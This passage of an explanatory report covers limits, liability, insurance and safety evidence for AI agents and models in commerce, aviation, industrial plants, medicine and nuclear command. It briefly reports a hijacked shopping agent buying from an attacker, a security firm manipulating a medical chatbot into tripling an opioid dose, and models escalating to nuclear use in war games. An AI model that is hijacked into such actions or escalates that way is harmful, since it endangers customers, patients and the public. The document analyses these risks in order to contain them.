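Ordinary software enforces these limits, so a persuasive web page can't raise them. But they don't prevent bad purchases below the limit. A hijacked agent with a $200 limit can still buy a worthless $199 ticket from the attacker's shop. The payment would look authorized because the customer did allow the agent to spend that much, so it may be harder to recover than a payment made with a stolen card. Scam victims have the same difficulty with bank transfers they made themselves.

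Even with a small spending limit for each customer, total losses may also be large. If one malicious shop tricked 100,000 agents into spending $199 each, it would take $19.9 million. A payment network can notice and stop this more easily than any single customer, because it can see many agents suddenly paying the same unfamiliar seller and can hold the money back.

### Who is liable when the model is wrong?

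The company that deploys a model usually faces the customer's claim first, as Air Canada did. It may try to recover the money from the model's developer, but suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability in the contract, often at about what the buyer has paid in fees. If the cap were a year's fees, a shop that pays $2,000 a month for an agent could recover at most $24,000 for a fault that cost it $400,000.

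The European Union's new Product Liability Directive strengthens some claims against developers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

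The directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an overpriced ticket or a promised refund that never comes. Those remain a matter for contract law, consumer law and each country's rules on negligence. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used only for professional purposes. It might therefore apply to a chatbot whose advice injured someone, but it would not cover most of the failures in this section. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

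### Why are insurers excluding generative AI?

A company can usually insure against liability, but insurers have become wary of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a general liability policy no longer has to cover certain claims arising from generative AI, such as injury, property damage or defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further. Its "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, is worded to apply to almost any use of AI. Because these exclusions are optional, two shops with the same chatbot may have very different cover, and each has to read its renewal terms to know what is excluded.

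Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about a single large claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that caused thousands of losses at the same time.

AI failures are harder to insure against when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $50,000. It charges each shop $600 a year, collecting $6 million. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, and almost always between 70 and 130, so it pays about $5 million in a typical year and about $6.5 million in a bad one. Now suppose all the shops use the same model, and a single fault has a 1% chance each year of hitting them all. The average cost is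 still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and has a 1% chance each year of owing $500 million, which is more than 80 years of premiums.

Selling more policies makes the first insurer safer but makes the second insurer's worst year worse. An insurer can respond by capping its total payout for any one fault, or by limiting how many of its customers rely on the same model. It first has to know which model each customer uses, including models hidden inside software the customer buys from others.

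Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy developed by the start-up Armilla, which can pay a company's legal costs and damages when a customer sues over a faulty AI tool. Armilla first assesses the model, and the policy pays if performance later falls below the assessed level, for example if accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. A company whose chatbot was wrong 5% of the time from the start would have to bear the cost of those errors itself. This is sensible because small recurring losses are a normal business cost, and insurance is for unusual ones. A buyer would need to check whether the policy also treats a successful attack as a drop in performance.

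### Which limits make these uses pay?

The refund agent in the earlier example became profitable when software capped each loss at $20. The cases above suggest similar limits on what else an agent is allowed to do.

| What the agent does | Limit set outside the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States rules and deadlines | The software inserts approved text or an official record | The agent picks the right text for the wrong situation |
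| Offers prices | The checkout rejects any price below cost plus a margin | The agent turns down a good sale or overcharges |
| Pays refunds | Money goes only to the card that paid, up to the recorded amount, with caps per customer and per day | Customers get refunds for goods they keep |
| Buys goods | It uses a prepaid balance with approved sellers, and a person approves unusual orders | It buys things nobody wants |

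The limit on what an agent can promise is the easiest to neglect, because text seems harmless compared with a payment. Air Canada's chatbot could have quoted the refund policy on the airline's website instead of writing its own. If no approved text fits a question, the agent can pass the question to a person. This matters most when the customer can't be compensated for a wrong answer, such as one about a voting deadline.

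The shop also has to decide how high to set the daily cap. Suppose an agent saves a shop $4,000 a day and normally pays $5,000 a day in proper refunds. If the software stops automatic refunds at $8,000 a day, a day of entirely fraudulent refunds costs the shop at most two days' savings. Once the limit is reached, honest customers have to wait for staff, so the shop should set it high enough that an ordinary busy day doesn't reach it. Reaching the limit should also alert someone who can switch the agent off, or the shop will lose another $8,000 the next morning.

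## Where is a single failure unacceptable, and what would a model have to prove?

Nobody can cap the harm of an airliner crash the way a shop can cap its refunds to keep losses survivable. When harm can't be capped, engineers decide in advance how rare a disaster must be, and regulators expect evidence that a system meets that target before lives depend on it.

### How rare must a catastrophe be?

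The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on failures that would do more harm. Its guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft.

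The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion limit to accident rates. Aircraft systems had caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the new objective was less than one. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each must be limited to a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about one in ten, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

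The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, with very narrow exceptions. It treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Three copies of a model voting on every command would probably count as one component under this rule, because the same input could cause errors in all three. A manufacturer therefore couldn't give a model sole control of something that could crash the aircraft, even if the model rarely made errors.

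Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that each level's target depends on how often the system has to act. A low-demand system, such as a home smoke alarm, acts at most once a year, and the standard limits its chance of failing when needed. A high-demand system acts more often. A continuous-mode system keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, and Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example. In both of these modes, the standard limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

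| Level | Low demand: chance of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

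Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how often the system has to act. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision once in 1,000 times. If it ran an emergency shutdown system that had to act once a year, it would meet the numerical target for SIL 2 and fail about once in 1,000 years. If it adjusted a valve every second, and every wrong adjustment was dangerous, it would fail about every 17 minutes.

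### Why can't testing alone prove it?

The 3/*n* rule, used earlier for attacks, shows how much testing a target requires. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

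To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That would take one copy about 340,000 years, or 10,000 copies running at once about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that the first failure would take over a million years to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 were. Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. A tester would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance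 of another billion.

A million simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion simulated hours in under two weeks. But in a 2011 article looking back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of ice on a sensor, the tests can't show how the system handles that ice.

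The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so testers need a new period without failures after each change. A new version of a language model is a much bigger change than a typical repair, and an operator who rents the model may not control when it changes.

The rule covers only inputs like those in the test, so it does not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. Nobody could have predicted the success of Gray Swan's improved attacker from three billion hours without a failure.

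Finding and fixing faults one by one has a similar limit, because the faults that cause frequent errors show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Running several separately written versions can't overcome this limit either, since Butler and Finelli found no justification for assuming that the versions fail independently.

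Regulators still approve flight software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, so it also relies on how carefully engineers develop them. The engineers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete, and verify that the design meets it. The more harm a failure could do, the more rigorous this work must be. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were still unhappy with this approach, because good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable product and there was little hard evidence of how much each practice helps.

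Language models are at a disadvantage even under this approach, because an engineer can trace a line of ordinary flight code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside a model. A developer who wants a model to make critical decisions therefore can't make up for the shortage of test hours in the usual way.

### Power, water and industrial control

A hijacked or mistaken controller could contaminate a city's drinking water or cause an explosion at a chemical plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with partners at home and in six other countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and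 can give operators plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary, but a plant must still obey its industry's safety laws.

The agencies sort a plant's systems into levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Simpler predictive models are already used at the lower levels, for example to spot early signs of a fault. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, with data exported from the plant. In one example, AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead so that staff can schedule repairs. The main risk the agencies list is that the company replaces equipment too early, which it can afford.

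The agencies' strongest safeguard is to send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system a way back in. A hijacked model then cannot reach the valves, although it can still give staff bad advice. The agencies also want a person involved in important decisions, and conventional automation or manual control ready as a fallback. The guidance acknowledges that both can fail, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it when AI controls equipment directly, and operators who depend on AI may forget how to run the plant by hand.

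### Aviation

In aviation, the worst failure is the loss of a full airliner or a collision between two. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It also says that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough without suitable training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

EASA divides AI into four levels, from software that only processes information (level 0) to systems that operate with little or no human intervention (level 3). In June 2026, EASA proposed guidance that covers level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It took comments on the proposal until 12 August. Its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, are also still a proposal. Weitering (2024) reports in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA's roadmap puts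 fully autonomous airliners at around 2050, while the FAA's gives no dates.

The FAA distinguishes AI that stays fixed once it is in use from AI that keeps learning. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that a system that keeps learning may become less safe as it adapts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify even fixed systems with confidence.

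Less critical work is already open to AI. EASA lists predictive maintenance and the analysis of safety data among the uses people are exploring. It suggests that a tool may not need separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This would suit a model that searches repair records for patterns, if engineers confirm each finding. The FAA has begun a project to use AI to reduce air traffic controllers' workload, but a participant said in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) that the project isn't focused on "safety critical functions".

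### Clinical decisions without a clinician

Normally only a licensed clinician may renew a prescription. In January 2026, Utah announced an exception under a state programme that relaxes rules for AI experiments. A system from the startup Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The worst failure is to renew a drug that has become dangerous for the patient. For example, some blood pressure drugs can seriously harm a fetus, so renewing one may be a grave mistake if the patient has become pregnant.

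The pilot's limits reduce this risk. The system can't start a new treatment, and the list excludes injections and controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system handles that class on its own, and it can pass doubtful cases to a doctor. A false alarm therefore means the patient waits, much as they would without the system.

Under the 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without a mistake would still be compatible with a true error rate of 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in a class with 100,000 renewals. Most of those might be harmless, but 250 renewals are too few to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. Doctors would have to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a dangerous mistake to show that such mistakes affect fewer than one in 10,000. Utah could get closer to that number by continuing to check a random sample after the first 250.

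In March 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin and repeating false claims about vaccines. The renewal system is separate from that chatbot, and the pilot excludes opioids, but the report is still a good reason to enforce the drug list and doses in ordinary software. A program that compares each renewal with the existing prescription would reject a tripled dose even if the model had approved it. It would not detect that a patient had concealed a pregnancy or a new symptom, which human prescribers can also miss.

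### Weapons and nuclear command

A mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, which no later success could make up for. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. It also doesn't cover the warning systems and intelligence reports a leader would rely on to decide. For other weapons, a 2023 US directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

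In nuclear crisis simulations published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model surrendered, although the rules allowed it. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

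These results can't give the probability that a model would start a real war. The models may have treated the crises as games in which nobody dies and the aim is to win, and Payne's rules determined which moves succeeded. Human players also sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more informative, because it shows that a model can look cautious under one set of conditions and aggressive under another. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have wrongly concluded that it was cautious. Nobody can check which test conditions are realistic for nuclear command, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

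Armed forces can use models more safely for work such as translation and supply planning. Summarizing intelligence may be riskier if a leader has ten minutes to respond to a warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, a reason that didn't depend on the satellites. An officer who received only a model's fluent summary of the satellite data would have had fewer grounds for doubting the warning.

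### What does the European Union count as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act regulates a wider range of uses. Its high-risk list includes AI that controls safety in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also includes AI that screens job applicants, marks students, assesses creditworthiness or prioritizes emergency calls, along with certain uses in policing, border control and the courts. A separate category covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

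The EU AI Act allows high-risk uses, but providers must manage the risks, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. The Act sets no numerical failure rate. It exempts some systems on its high-risk list that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and it doesn't apply to purely military systems. Aviation has its own rules, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act.

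These duties were supposed to begin in August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a company that screens job applicants with a model must comply with older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, but not with the Act's high-risk requirements.

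### Can a simpler controller overrule the model?

A model can take part in dangerous work without being trusted if something simpler can always overrule it. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A complex controller, in this case the model, does the ordinary work while a simple monitor watches the state of the system. If the system gets close to an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the backup, the switching mechanism and the sensors these parts use, but not the complex controller.

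Suppose a model controls the flow of a chemical into a 1,000-litre tank, at up to 5 litres a second. An emergency valve takes 20 seconds to close, so up to 100 litres can enter after the monitor triggers it. The monitor checks the level once a second, so another 5 litres may enter between checks, and its sensor may be wrong by 15 litres. If the monitor closes the valve whenever the sensor reads 880 litres or more, the tank can't overflow, whatever commands the model sends. This holds even if an attacker controls the model, provided the attacker can't reach the monitor.

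The US Air Force has used the same idea on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a pilot in place of the model. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, software rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. The software doesn't have to detect whether the pilot has fainted or misjudged the height.

The method needs a danger that sensors can measure and a safe action to fall back on. A tank has both. In medical diagnosis, no sensor detects a wrong answer, and withholding treatment may be as harmful as giving the wrong one. An airliner can't stop in flight, so its backup must be able to fly and land it.

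A bad model can also make an accident more likely by triggering the emergency system too often. Suppose that system fails once in every 1,000 demands. If the model pushes the tank to its limit once a year, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years. If a hijacked model does so every hour, the tank will overflow in about six weeks on average. Under IEC 61508, the emergency system would then be operating in high-demand rather than low-demand mode, and its designers may never have assessed it for that. The operator should count how often the emergency system takes over, and switch the model off if the number rises.

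Models can also help build the simple controller. A model could write the monitor's code and a proof that the code closes the valve in time, and a checker such as Lean could verify the proof before anyone installs the code. The model would have no role while the plant was running. Littlewood and Strigini's caution about proofs still applies, because the proof covers a description of the equipment, and the real valve may be slower than the description assumes.

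### What goes into a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the tank, the main claim might be that an overflow will happen less than once in 1,000 years. It would depend on at least four smaller claims:

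1. The sensor is accurate to within 15 litres.
2. The valve closes within 20 seconds.
3. The model can't alter the monitor, the sensor or the valve.
4. The model pushes the tank to its limit no more than once a year.

Engineers can support the first two claims with measurements and the third by inspecting the wiring and the network. Only the fourth concerns the model's behaviour, and only the fourth could become false because of an attack or a new version. If the operator programs the monitor to keep the valve shut after its first activation until a person has investigated, the fourth claim no longer depends on the model either. Such improvements are easier to find in a written argument than in a long list of test results.

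A safety case also has to allow for the chance that its argument is wrong. Suppose it concludes that a system fails once in 1,000 demands, but there is a 1% chance that a basic assumption is false, in which case the system fails every time. The overall chance of failure is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the claimed figure. More testing under the same assumption would hardly lower the overall chance of failure. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini said they would emphasize this kind of doubt more if they rewrote their original paper.

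Safety cases can become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, given its long record. A developer who writes the safety case for its own model has a similar reason to assume the model is safe. An independent reviewer should therefore look for ways each claim could be false, and have the authority to stop the deployment.

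### People fail too

Opponents of these restrictions argue that models should be compared with the people who do the work now. Clinicians misdiagnose patients, and tired operators misread alarms. If a model would do better, they say, every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose clinicians make a fatal mistake in one of every 10,000 decisions of some kind, and a model would make half as many. Over a million such decisions a year, using the model would save 50 lives.

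Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning for robotic surgery in 1993. They wrote that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly by operating where a surgeon could not. A system that renews prescriptions should not have to demonstrate a billion safe hours, and the evidence it does need is much easier to get. If a model made no fatal mistakes in 30,000 decisions, testers could be 95% confident that it was no worse than the clinicians in the example. A real trial would be feasible but would have to be larger, because even a model with half the clinicians' rate of fatal mistakes would probably make at least one in 30,000 decisions.

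One reply is that people understand human failures much better. Hospitals and airlines have spent decades designing procedures around fatigue, distraction and poor communication, but models fail in less familiar ways. The chatbot in an earlier section gave opposite advice on two nearly identical descriptions of an emergency, which few doctors would do. Accident statistics can also understate what people contribute, because they record the crashes that pilots cause but not most of the crashes they prevent. A fair trial would have to include the rare emergencies in which human improvisation matters most.

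A more serious problem is that copies of a model can all fail at once. Doctors make different mistakes on different days, so colleagues and pharmacists have a chance to notice each one. A model that halves the average number of deaths might still be unacceptable if it could kill thousands on its worst day. Operators can reduce this danger by introducing updates gradually and keeping enough clinicians to take over, but both reduce the savings.

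Critics also argue that nobody can punish a model or take away its licence. This objection is weaker, because the law can hold a company responsible instead. The FAA's roadmap, for example, places responsibility on the system's designer and the AI's developer. A liable company can compensate victims' families and has a reason to be careful, but it couldn't compensate anyone after a nuclear war.

The comparison with people therefore favours a model most strongly when each mistake affects one patient, human care is poor or unavailable, and a doctor can take over doubtful cases. The comparison is much weaker support for a model that controls a reactor or advises on a nuclear launch, because average performance can't show how the system would behave in a single critical emergency. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could set looser targets for some systems, at least early in their use,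 but that this should be an open political decision about acceptable risk. Engineers can estimate how many people a looser target might kill, but the people who would bear that risk should have a say in whether to accept it.
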